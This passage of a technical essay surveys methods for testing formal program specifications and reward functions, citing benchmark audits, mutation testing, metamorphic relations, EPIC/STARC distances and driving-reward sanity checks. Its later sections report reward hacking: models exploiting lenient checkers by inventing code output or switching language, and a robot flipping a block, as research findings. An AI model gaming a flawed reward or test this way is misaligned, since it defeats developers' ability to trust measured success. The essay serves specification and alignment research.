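Some of these flaws appear only on inputs that a test suite is likely to omit. Suppose a task asks a program to double positive numbers. The correct specification is "if n > 0, then the result is 2n", but someone writes "n > 0 and the result is 2n". For n = 5, both versions accept 10 and reject everything else. For n = −1, the faulty version rejects every output, so no program can satisfy it on all inputs. If the test suite contains only positive numbers, all three checks will pass. A specification that omits an edge case, such as an empty list, can pass for the same reason.

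Missing brackets should be easier to find. Suppose the task is to add 1 to every number in a list. The specification is meant to require that the output has the same length as the input and that, if i is a position in the input, the output's element at i is 1 more than the input's. In Lean, "and" binds more tightly than "implies", so without brackets Lean parses this as "if the output has the same length and i is a position in the input, then the output's element at i is 1 more than the input's". An output of the wrong length makes the "if" part false, so the specification accepts it. For the input [1, 2], it accepts [2, 3, 9]. Any mutation that inserts or deletes an element would expose the flaw.

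Yet Feng and colleagues flagged only 2 of the 12 specifications with missing brackets. This may be partly because Thakur and colleagues deliberately wrote CLEVER's specifications using logical statements that Lean can't simply evaluate. This prevents a language model from copying the specification into its program, but it also makes random testing harder, since testing requires checking whether a given output satisfies the specification. Bounded enumeration works for only some of these statements.

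Sosso and colleagues suggest that benchmark authors could catch many of these mistakes with random tests plus an AI reviewer. They point in particular to 48 specifications with recurring errors in using Lean, such as missing brackets. But Feng and colleagues' tests flagged only 9 of those 48, and 5 of the other 32. On this evidence, the reviewer would have to catch most of the mistakes unless the tests improved considerably.

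The audit also disagreed with three of the 17 specifications that Feng and colleagues had flagged. It judged one sound, and in the other two it found the reference and the agent's specification to be different but defensible readings of the task. Such disagreements often concern unusual inputs, or whether the output must be in a particular order. If a task asks for the positive numbers in a list without mentioning their order, a specification that accepts any order is defensible, but the uniqueness check will flag it. The CLEVER team had acknowledged all of Feng and colleagues' reports and later accepted the audit too, so their acknowledgement doesn't settle who was right about these three.

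### Why proving a program correct doesn't replace these checks

Attempts to prove a program correct expose some faulty specifications. In Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, the prover worked on VERINA's 189 pairs of programs and specifications. It proved that the program satisfied the specification in 160 cases and violated it in 23, leaving 6 unresolved. One of the 23 was a task to find the k most frequent numbers in a list. For the list [4, 1, 2, 1, 4] and k = 2, the numbers 4 and 1 both appear twice, and the specification requires tied numbers to be in order of first appearance. The proof established only that the program's answer violated the specification, but Harmonic blamed the specification's treatment of ties.

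Sosso and colleagues measured how often proof attempts miss flawed specifications in CLEVER. Their Claude-based agent wrote programs for the reference specifications and tried to prove the programs correct. It identified a flawed specification in 44 of the 81 faulty tasks, but in 34 others it produced a program with a valid proof. These 34 included 13 of the 17 tasks with flaws that typically weaken a specification, and 21 of the other 64. The random tests are most useful when a specification is too weak, because the uniqueness check looks for wrong outputs that the specification accepts.

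### What the tests missed in LeetProof's own specifications

The comparison with VERINA also measured how well LeetProof wrote specifications in the first place. Feng and colleagues sorted the 188 results into six categories:

| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Different because the reference was flawed | 16 |
| Slightly different but valid precondition | 14 |
| Defensible reading of an ambiguous task | 3 |
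| Too strong because of an unrequested requirement | 2 |
| Incorrect | 3 |
| Total | 188 |

The researchers count the first four categories as correct or defensible and give a subtotal of 169 (89.9%), but the figures add up to 183 (97.3%). They may have left out the 14 valid preconditions, which would give 169. The recount agrees, apart from rounding, with their overall conclusion that LeetProof captured the intended meaning in 97.4% of cases. They judged the disputed cases themselves, and in 33 of the 183 they had to decide that a specification was acceptable even though it wasn't equivalent to the reference.

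The random tests caught two errors that the AI reviewer had missed, which leaves five faulty specifications instead of seven. They also uncovered a set of test cases that violated its own precondition. Two of seven is a modest result, but the sample is small and the tests could only find errors that the reviewer had let through. If the tests had run first, they might have caught some of the errors that the reviewer found.

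Feng and colleagues report that all five remaining errors made the specification too strict. Two were the unrequested requirements, and the other three specifications rejected correct outputs in some edge cases. One of these three wrongly limited how often something could occur, and in another the language model mistakenly applied an input limit to the output. The paper's list of categories attributes two of the three to preconditions, but its later discussion describes all three as excessive restrictions on the output.

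These mistakes went undetected because the expected outputs in the test cases happened to satisfy the incorrect limits. Suppose a task is to add up a list of numbers, each at most 100, and the specification wrongly requires the total to be at most 100 too. A test case with input [20, 30] and expected output 50 passes all three checks. The input [60, 70] would expose the error, because the specification rejects the correct total, 130.

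Generating more random outputs for [20, 30] would not show that the specification is too strong. The uniqueness check only detects wrong outputs that the specification accepts, so extra restrictions make the check easier to pass. A specification that accepted the expected output for each test input and rejected everything else would pass every check, but it would be useless for any other input. To find a specification that is too strong, the tester needs more correct outputs, which a random generator cannot identify.

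## Where the expected answers come from

Only an oracle can supply those correct outputs. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. The function should return false for 1900, because a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, but nobody could learn that by running the function. Often there is no oracle, or using it would take too many resources, and programmers call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) lists compilers, simulators and search engines among the programs with this problem.

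Expected results can also be wrong in tests of specifications. Liu (1999), in *Verifying Consistency and Validity of Formal Specifications by Testing*, gives the example of a rule that a customer's number must be at least 10 and less than 1,000. The tester expects the rule to accept customer 1999, but it doesn't. Liu concludes that the rule is faulty and that the intended limit may have been 10,000, but only "assuming there is no error in the expected result". If the intended limit was 1,000, the rule is correct and the tester was wrong about customer 1999, so the test shows only that the rule and the tester's expectation disagree.

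### What a tester can check without an oracle

Liu distinguishes a specification's validity (whether it expresses what users want) from its consistency (whether anything can satisfy it). Checking consistency doesn't require expected answers. A single customer with the number 11 shows that the rule can be satisfied, whatever its author intended.

Some weak specifications are also recognisable without knowing the task. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) describes a set of tools for testing Dafny specifications, one of which checks which inputs and outputs a postcondition mentions. A postcondition that never mentions the input, or puts no limits on the output, is almost certainly missing something. The tool gives a milder warning when a postcondition constrains only part of the output. When the researchers followed up these warnings in six open-source verified systems, they found five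 bugs. Two were in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services, where a program could "encrypt" any message as a single zero byte and still pass verification.

This check is easy to run, but it doesn't show whether a postcondition has the right content. If a specification of sorting requires only that the output be a permutation of the input, it mentions the whole input and the whole output, so the tool reports no problem. Finding the missing requirement, that the output be in order, takes some knowledge of what sorting is.

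### Worked examples from the task author

Expected answers come most directly from the person who wants the program. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs*, Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026) had language models write specifications for 110 small Dafny programs that came with English descriptions and test cases. Dafny checks such test cases using only the specification, not the program's code. One test searches for 3 in the list [3, 2, 1, 3] and requires the result to be position 0 or 3. It fails if the postcondition doesn't guarantee this.

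LeetProof's uniqueness check would raise a false alarm here, because it allows only one right answer. Faria and colleagues avoid this by listing every acceptable answer. However, their test can't detect a specification that is too strong. A postcondition that requires position 0 also guarantees "0 or 3", so it passes. To catch this, they added statements that Dafny should *fail* to prove, such as "the result is 0".

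In a manual comparison, 106 of the 110 specifications were logically equivalent to ones written by experts. Of the other four, one required the program to return the first match, which the task had not asked for, and three omitted a restriction on the inputs. When the researchers added the statements that should fail, Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all four. The result is encouraging, though the programs were short and the models could see working code.

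### Proving individual test cases

A tester can't always compute whether a specification accepts an example, especially if the specification makes claims about infinitely many values. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) uses a prover instead. For each test case, the method replaces the program with a stub that fixes the input and the expected output, and Dafny tries to prove that the postcondition holds. Like LeetProof, the method also tries mutated outputs, up to five per test case, and measures how often the proof fails.

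One task is to find the elements that two arrays share. For [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], the expected answer is [4, 5]. GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that requires every element of the result to be in both arrays, with no repeats. It accepts [4, 5] but also [4], because it doesn't require the result to contain *all* the shared elements. The people who built the dataset had labelled this specification as strong, but it rejected only 60% of the mutated outputs.

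Three other specifications with the same label were right to reject their expected outputs. Somebody had made mistakes while copying the test cases from another language. One test gave the cube of 5 as 25.

A proof can fail because the statement is false or because the prover isn't good enough. Lahiri counts a failed proof as a rejection because the prover has just managed an almost identical proof for the right output. That seems reasonable for simple cases, but provers can also fail on the right output. For *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026), Yang, Li and colleagues wrote and reviewed 164 specifications by hand for the prover Rocq, then asked language models to prove that each one accepted its known correct outputs. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, managed this for every test case in only 50 of the 164 tasks (30%). With specifications it had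 written itself, it succeeded in 46 tasks (28%). Since it did about as badly with the handwritten specifications, the 28% isn't good evidence that its own were bad.

*Spec-Harness* handles this more carefully. It uses the prover to try to prove either that the specification accepts an output or that it rejects it, and excludes the case from the score if neither proof succeeds.

### Reference programs and their mutants

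A trusted program can supply correct outputs for as many inputs as the tester wants. LeetProof's overly strong specifications passed because there were too few correct outputs to check them against. *Spec-Harness* uses trusted programs to generate its tests, and on one of its benchmarks, five inputs per task exercised 98.7% of the branches in the reference programs. But somebody has to write the program first, which gives up much of the advantage of testing a specification early. The outputs also reflect the program's arbitrary choices, such as always returning the first match.

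*FitSpec* (Braquehais and Runciman, 2016) uses a correct program to find weaknesses in a list of properties. The Haskell tool makes mutants of a function by changing its results on a few small inputs, then checks whether each mutant still satisfies the properties. If one does, the properties are too weak to tell it apart from the original.

One of their examples has five properties of sorting. The output must be in order, have the same length as the input and start with the smallest element, and the other two properties both require it to contain the same values as the input. Of 4,000 mutants, 3 still satisfy all five. The simplest of them sorts every list correctly except [0, 0, 1], which it turns into [0, 1, 1]. That output is in order, has three elements, starts with 0 and contains only 0 and 1. The user can rule out this mutant by adding a property that each value must appear equally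 often in the input and the output.

Because FitSpec changes whole functions, it can also test properties that involve several calls. For example, applying "not" twice should return the original value, but a function that does nothing has this property too. The method has two main weaknesses:

- It treats the original function as correct. If that function wrongly dropped repeated elements, the tool would encourage the user to write properties that require this.
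- It treats any difference from the original as an error, so tasks with several right answers cause false alarms, as they do in LeetProof.

Even if no mutants survive, Braquehais and Runciman regard the properties' completeness as a conjecture, since an untested mutant might pass.

### Mutated specifications and hand-written proofs

Goldweber and colleagues' IronSpec mutates the specification rather than the program. It makes one small change at a time, such as replacing "at most" with "less than", and discards changes that weaken a postcondition or make the specification vacuous. It then reruns the original proof with each remaining change. If the proof still succeeds, the program does something that the original specification didn't require.

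Someone then has to decide whether the specification should have required it. Goldweber and colleagues found 61 such mutations across the specifications they tested, and judged 13 to be false alarms because the omission was deliberate. Others led them to bugs in two real systems. In one, a verified file server, the specification allowed a program to always respond to certain requests with an error. This approach can miss a flaw if the program and the specification contain the same mistake, because the program then does nothing better than the specification requires.

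IronSpec's third method requires more work from the tester, who writes a test case and uses Dafny to prove that the specification accepts or rejects it. For example, a sorting specification should reject [42, 500] as the result of sorting [42, 1, 500]. If the proof fails, the tester tries to prove the opposite. If that succeeds, the specification definitely contradicts the tester's expectation.

The researchers used this method on QBFT, a protocol that lets a network of computers agree on a blockchain even if some of them are dishonest. Its specification includes a description of what a dishonest computer can do. In one test case, such a computer copied a signed approval from one message into another, which the specification wrongly ruled out. In another, it used approvals from honest computers that it had never received, which the specification wrongly allowed. A third bug was related to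 the second. The protocol's safety proof had succeeded only because these errors offset each other, and it failed when the researchers corrected the first one.

IronSpec found ten bugs in the six real systems, and the systems' developers confirmed them all. The tools narrowed the search considerably, but Goldweber and colleagues write that "human intuition is always the final oracle", and every finding depended on a person's judgement about what the system was supposed to do.

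### Metamorphic relations

Sometimes people can't judge an individual output but still know how two outputs should be related. Suppose a program calculates the shortest route between two places in a large road network. Checking by hand that the shortest distance is 412 km would be impractical. But if every road is two-way, the distance from A to B must equal the distance from B to A. If the program gives 412 km in one direction and 415 km in the other, at least one answer is wrong.

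This is a metamorphic relation. The method comes from *Metamorphic Testing* (2020), the online version of a 1998 report, which proposes it for building new test cases from ones that a program has already passed. *Retromorphic Testing* (2023) calls methods like this "partial" oracles. An incorrect program can still satisfy the relation, for example by doubling every distance or always returning 0.

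Metamorphic relations can also test specifications. Shuffling a list of integers doesn't change the result of sorting it, so a specification of sorting should accept the same outputs before and after the shuffle. Consider three postconditions, with the proposed outputs chosen at random:

| Postcondition | Input [3, 1, 2] | Input [1, 2, 3] | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending and identical to the input | Rejects [1, 2, 3] | Accepts [1, 2, 3] | Flaw found |
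| Ascending and the same length as the input | Accepts [0, 0, 0] | Accepts [0, 0, 0] | Flaw missed |
| Ascending and a permutation of the input | Accepts [1, 2, 3] | Accepts [1, 2, 3] | No flaw |

The first postcondition is too strong, and the relation exposes this without anyone supplying the sorted list. This is useful because output mutations are poor at finding postconditions that are too strong. The second postcondition is too weak, but the relation misses this because the postcondition is wrong in the same way on both inputs.

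The relation also comes from somebody's understanding of the task. If the user wanted people sorted by age, with those of the same age kept in their original order, the relation would be wrong because shuffling the input could change the right answer.

*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, 2026) applied the idea to language models that write specifications for computer hardware. Reordering a condition from "a and b and c" to "c and b and a", renaming the signals or adding unnecessary brackets shouldn't affect the specification. After such changes, two small open models got 9.7% to 27.0% of their previously correct answers wrong. In one case, renaming the signals raised a model's overall accuracy from 53.9% to 63.7%, although 19.5% of its previously correct answers became wrong. Aditi could measure these effects only by comparing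 the answers with reference specifications. Checking only whether a model's answers agreed before and after a change would have missed any mistake it made both times.

### How faithful are machine-written specifications?

Language models often write a specification after seeing a program, and that program may be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave models 903 faulty C programs from programming contests, along with the original English requirements. They didn't tell the models that the programs were faulty. A faithful specification should make verification fail, since the program doesn't do what the requirement asks. The results were as follows:

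| Model | Faithful specification | Passed by matching the program's mistake | Passed by being too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 222 (24.6%) | 48 | 35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 235 (26.0%) | 27 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 219 (24.3%) | 36 | 33 |

Most of the remaining specifications had syntax errors, misstated the requirement or were too complicated to classify automatically. The last group was especially large for GPT-5.5 (303 specifications), so its real success rate may be higher. The researchers had also turned off the models' thinking mode.

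Verification wrongly succeeded in 185 cases. In 111 of these (60%), the specification described the faulty program's behaviour instead of the requirement. Unlike an ordinary weak specification, such a specification may reject a correct program. Asking models to work out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement before looking at the code raised the total number of faithful specifications only from 676 to 680. Adding rounds of revision raised the total to 799, although GPT-5.5's count was slightly lower with revision (251) than without it (256).

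These figures are far below the 96% in Faria and colleagues' study. The programs and languages differ, so the studies aren't directly comparable. But Faria and colleagues also used correct programs, and they accepted a specification only if it passed the task author's tests.

*Spec-Harness* examined specifications for Java programs that a verifier had already accepted. Of 14,934 specifications written by language models and older automatic tools, only 35.6% both accepted at least three-quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three-quarters of the wrong ones, and 22.7% had no postcondition. Coding agents did better when they could see their scores on a separate set of tests. For example, the share of tasks on which OpenAI's Codex met this standard rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on another. Those tests relied on trusted reference programs, which a new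 project wouldn't have.

### Who checks the tests?

Tests can be wrong just like specifications, as the mistakes in Lahiri's and LeetProof's test cases show. Checking the tests would require another oracle, which somebody would also have to check. Specification testing might therefore seem only to move the problem from the specification to the tests.

The reply is that the tests don't have to be perfect. A specification and a worked example express the same intention in very different ways, so a mistake in one is unlikely to match a mistake in the other. When a specification requires the cube of n and a test expects 25 for n = 5, they conflict, and anyone who looks into it will quickly see which is wrong. A mistake escapes only if both are wrong and still agree. The probability that both are wrong is

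$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{specification wrong}) \times P(\text{test wrong} \mid \text{specification wrong})$$

If a specification and its test are each wrong 10% of the time and the mistakes are independent, both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of the time. But if a wrong specification always comes with a matching wrong test, both are wrong 0.1 × 1, or 10%, of the time, and the test catches none of the wrong specifications. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI systems that review each other's code, and describes two models from the same family as "two samples from the same prior".

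The ambiguous request to remove duplicates was also a task in Lahiri's dataset. The task was to remove every copy of a repeated number, but GPT-4's specification kept one copy of each. The tests, which came independently from an existing benchmark, exposed the misreading. If GPT-4 had written the tests from the same misreading, the specification would have passed.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a language model wrote tests after seeing faulty code, it often repeated the fault in the tests. Their fault detection rate was only 14%, far lower than that of tests the model wrote independently. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that giving the testing to a second AI agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's misunderstanding, for instance by reading its code or explanations. Even then, two copies of one model may misread a requirement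 in the same way, and the paper leaves open whether separating them is enough.

In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) try to separate reading the specification from reading the requirement. One model translates the formal specification into English without seeing the original requirement, and another judges whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. If the specification keeps one copy of each number, a translator that hasn't seen the requirement has no reason to describe it as removing every copy. The judge could still misread the requirement.

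Separation also doesn't make the tests accurate. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote test suites from only a description of the software. Depending on the model, just 30% to 56% of the suites accepted a correct program written by a person. Claude Fable 5's suites had the highest acceptance rate, 56%, but rejected only 13% of the wrong programs. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 84% of the wrong programs but accepted the correct one only 42% of the time. The figures for wrong programs come from small samples. With tests like these, many conflicts would be false alarms, and a model that automatically revised the specification after each conflict could easily make it worse.

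A person can often resolve such a conflict without reading formal notation. In the example of removing duplicates, the user only has to say whether [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 2, 3, 4] or [1, 3, 4]. But different users may give different answers. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) calls it unreasonable to assume that every system has a single true oracle, since engineers and users can disagree about what the software should do. A specification that exactly matches one person's intention can therefore be wrong for another.

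## Whether a training objective can be tested like a specification

A specification defines which outputs are correct, and a training objective defines which behaviour earns reward. A tester can compare a specification with people's intentions before anyone writes a program to satisfy it. By the same reasoning, a tester should be able to compare an objective with people's intentions before anyone trains a model on it. This argument needs four conditions to hold:

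- (a) The tester can evaluate the objective cheaply on any output.
- (b) Someone can say whether a sampled output is what people wanted.
- (c) The flaws that matter turn up in the sample.
- (d) The objective and its inputs stay the same during training.

The robot arm that flipped a Lego block instead of stacking it is a favourable case for this kind of testing. The reward, the height of the block's bottom face, takes almost no time to compute, and anyone can see that an upside-down block on the table isn't a stack. Placing blocks at random would soon produce an upside-down one, though moving the arm at random might never flip one. But if the designers later switch to a taller block, the old test results may no longer apply.

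Specifications meet condition (d) fairly easily, because the precondition fixes the set of inputs and a proof covers all of them. A reward's inputs, however, include the policy's own behaviour, which training is supposed to change, and the surroundings can change too. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out that designers have particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward may cause bad behaviour in new ones, such as unfamiliar terrain. They therefore treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of those training scenarios.

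### False positives and false negatives

A reward that is too weak accepts bad outputs or scores them highly (false positives), while one that is too strong rejects good outputs or gives them low scores (false negatives). During training, false positives look like success because the measured reward rises whether the model has learned the task or found a flaw in the reward. False negatives look like slow learning, which gives developers a reason to investigate. The same asymmetry lets weak specifications go unnoticed.

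In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They knew the right answers, so they could deliberately add errors to the program that checked the models' work and still measure true accuracy. One faulty checker rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format. The models learned to avoid that format and eventually became about as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker. Another faulty checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. By about training step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost every answer then earned full reward, so the models had little left to learn from and their accuracy stalled at a mediocre level.

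Other faulty checkers accepted any response that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept doing the arithmetic, and accuracy again stalled. When it was "python", they wrote Python-like code, invented its output and ended up with almost no correct answers. The error rate at the start of training didn't predict these outcomes, and accuracy could collapse even if the checker initially accepted very few wrong answers. A test on the untrained model's responses might therefore find the flaw but badly underestimate the harm. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in training a model to judge whether Python functions have bugs. Two rewards that have the same average value at the start can lead to opposite results, because only one makes the model better at finding valid counterexamples.

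These experiments don't prove that false positives are always worse than false negatives, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explicitly declines to draw that conclusion from its results. False negatives can also encourage unwanted behaviour. One of Egashira and colleagues' checkers rejected correct answers in English, and a model could satisfy it by switching to another language. Measuring accuracy alone would not reveal this switch.

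Testing before training can work when the conditions roughly hold. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small language models on 250 Python exercises, each with about three tests that determined the reward. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted the false positives, which passed these tests but failed a larger set of about 100. The exercises with the most false positives were largely the ones where training later rewarded wrong programs (a rank correlation of 0.80). The rate of false positives stayed flat over the 400 training steps, so the untrained model's solutions remained a good guide. The weak tests did little harm, though. They inflated the measured reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained on the larger set did only 0.20 points better on new exercises.

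### Rewards are graded and add up over time

A reward of 4, like a reward model's score, is neither right nor wrong by itself, so tests of a reward usually have to compare outcomes.

They also have to compare whole trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions. Reinforcement learning maximises the return, which is the total reward over a trajectory:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

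Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Rewards that each look sensible can together encourage behaviour nobody wanted.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, give an example from a simple game on a 4 × 4 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. One expert chose these rewards:

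| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

The expert reasoned, correctly, that being neither hungry nor thirsty is best and being both is worst. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. A hungry agent at the water earns 0.3 on most steps. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has a 61% chance of becoming thirsty on the way there, and then it loses 1 on every step until it drinks again. A tester who checked one state at a time would probably approve this reward. Comparing the return from visiting the food with the return from staying at the water would expose the flaw.

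### Different rewards for the same behaviour

Two reward functions can also give different numbers but rank policies the same way, as when every reward is doubled. A less obvious example is potential shaping, which adds hints to the reward to help an agent learn.

Suppose a robot has to reach a distant goal. A reward paid only at the goal gives it little to learn from, so the designer adds 9 points for each step from square A to square B, which is closer. If stepping back costs nothing, the robot can go back and forth forever and collect 9 points each time. Potential shaping avoids this by assigning each state s a potential Φ(s), and adding the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

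$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Let A have potential 0, B have potential 10, and γ be 0.9. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 points, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The move back happens one step later, so its discounted value is 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the round trip adds nothing.

Over an endless trajectory, these additions sum to minus the potential of the starting state, whatever the robot does. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proved that potential shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all trajectories that start from the same state. According to Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, any other kind of addition will change the best policies for some combination of reward and environment.

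A tester who compared the shaped and original rewards value by value would see −10 instead of 0 for a step backwards and report a flaw that doesn't exist. A fair comparison has to ignore such differences.

### Comparing rewards without training a policy

The usual way to evaluate a reward is to train a policy on it and observe how the policy behaves. This takes a lot of computation, and bad behaviour may come from the training algorithm rather than the reward. Good behaviour can also hide a flawed reward. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward that ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst of the three.

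Their alternative, called EPIC, measures the distance between two rewards directly. It begins by removing any potential shaping from each reward R. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random, and let m̄ be the average of m over random states. The adjusted reward is then

$$R_{\text{adjusted}}(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar{m}$$

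If shaping raises the potential of s′, it raises the reward for arriving there but lowers m(s′), the average reward for leaving, and the two effects cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, and converts it to a distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$$

Rewards that differ only in shaping and scale have a distance of 0. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and exact opposites have a distance of 1.

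EPIC comes with a guarantee about regret, which is the return people lose, measured by the true reward R, if an agent follows the best policy for the other reward instead:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{16K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D$$

‖R‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is larger when the sample under-represents the transitions that the two best policies make. If the sample omits any of these transitions, no finite K works and the guarantee no longer holds. This is condition (c) in mathematical form. Even with good coverage, the bound is loose, because at γ = 0.99 it multiplies the distance by 1,600K‖R‖₂.

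*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) improved on EPIC with a family of distances that also account for how the environment works. Suppose an action leads to one of two states with equal probability. A reward of 1 for either state is equivalent to a reward of 2 for one and 0 for the other, since both average 1. The EPIC distance between these rewards may be greater than 0, but the STARC distance is 0. A STARC distance is 0 exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way.

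Let J(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward. If the other reward rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁, then

$$J(\pi_1) - J(\pi_2) \le U \cdot (\max J - \min J) \cdot d$$

where U is a constant. This limits the harm from any switch that the other reward approves, as a fraction of the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's guarantee covers only the two best policies, which training may never reach. STARC also has a lower bound: if the distance is large, the other reward approves at least one correspondingly harmful switch.

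Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.856 for a STARC distance and 0.778 for EPIC. The distance is harder to estimate in continuous environments. In a simulation of a robot arm, a shaped version of the true reward should have had a distance of 0 from it, but the estimate was 0.90. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, with a random reward at 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward at 1.71.

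Both methods test whether a reward is wrong by comparing it with the true reward, but a developer who had the true reward could simply train on it. Comparing a specification with a reference raises the same difficulty. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest looking for clusters of similar rewards learned by different methods, since larger clusters are more likely to be right. However, methods that learn from similar data can make the same mistakes, just as a language model can misread a requirement in both a specification and its tests.

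### Eight sanity checks for driving rewards

People can often recognise a bad outcome without knowing the true reward. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, used such judgements in eight checks, which they applied to rewards from research on self-driving cars. Failing any of the top four checks in this table indicates a real problem, and failing any of the others is a warning:

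| Check | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving instead of results, with no guarantee such as potential shaping provides |
| Preference order | The reward prefers a trajectory that people agree is worse |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts risks that people wouldn't |
| Learnable loopholes | Trained policies behave badly in ways that the reward encourages |
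| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something people care about, such as passenger comfort |
| Redundant attributes | Two parts of the reward count the same outcome |
| Trial and error | The designer adjusted the reward until trained agents did well |
| Incomplete description | The publication omits details such as the discount factor |

Only the check for loopholes requires a trained policy. The checks for preference order and risk tolerance are most like specification testing, because they test the reward on a concrete case with a known answer.

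To check preference order, Knox and colleagues compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Nine of the ten rewards they studied in detail allowed this comparison, and seven of the nine preferred the crash. (One of the seven came from a racing video game, where crashing is arguably less serious.) Here are the estimated returns for one reward that failed, from the driving simulator CARLA, and one that passed, from a study of intersections:

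| Trajectory | CARLA | Intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Crash halfway | 501 | −10.1 |
| Stay parked | 0 | −1 |
| Arrive safely | 1,003 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route has already gained 500 points. Totally destroying the car subtracts 0.00002 points.

The intersection reward ranks the three trajectories correctly, but it still has to pass the check on risk. It pays 1 point for crossing, and subtracts 10 for a collision and 0.01 for every fifth of a second. A safe crossing takes about four seconds, or 20 time steps, so it earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A crash halfway earns −0.1 − 10 = −10.1, and waiting out the 20-second limit earns −1. Let p be the probability of a safe crossing at which the reward is indifferent between driving and waiting:

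$$-1 = 0.8p - 10.1(1-p)$$

This gives p = 9.1/10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on nearly one crossing in six. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this is one collision every 0.11 km.

Even the strictest of the nine rewards would allow a car to crash about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues estimate a drunk 16- or 17-year-old does. This figure depends on assumptions about speeds and distances, but reasonable changes to those assumptions are unlikely to close a gap that large.

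A designer might reply that a severe penalty for collisions would teach an inexperienced agent never to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper level as the agent improves. The objective would then change during training, contrary to condition (d), so a tester would have to check the final version as well as the initial one.

The checks take little effort and evidently find serious flaws, but they use hand-picked trajectories, which makes them more like a programmer's worked examples than a property-based test. A reward that correctly ranks a crash, a parked car and a safe trip could still misrank a trajectory that nobody thought to include.

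### How well experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues also found faulty rewards in the game with food and water, so the difficulty of driving may not fully explain the faulty driving rewards. They gave 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward and train an agent. Then they calculated the best policy under each reward, which is possible in such a small game. Of the 30 rewards, 25 (83%) led to the intended behaviour when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 (47%) did when they were in opposite corners.

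Eleven rewards worked in the easy layout and failed in the hard one, so they would have passed a test that used only the easy layout. Calling the participants experts is slightly generous, since seven were undergraduates, but most were doctoral students and the game was very simple. Booth later summed up the evidence in *On Specification Data* by saying that experts "are bad at writing reward functions".

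The most common mistake, shown in the table of hunger and thirst, was to judge how good each state was by itself. Of the 30 participants, 83% did this, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate. Almost all (97%) added hints to help the agent learn, although the available algorithms could learn without them. Many also fitted the reward to the algorithm they were using. Among 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 had discarded a reward that did much better than the one they submitted with at least one standard algorithm.

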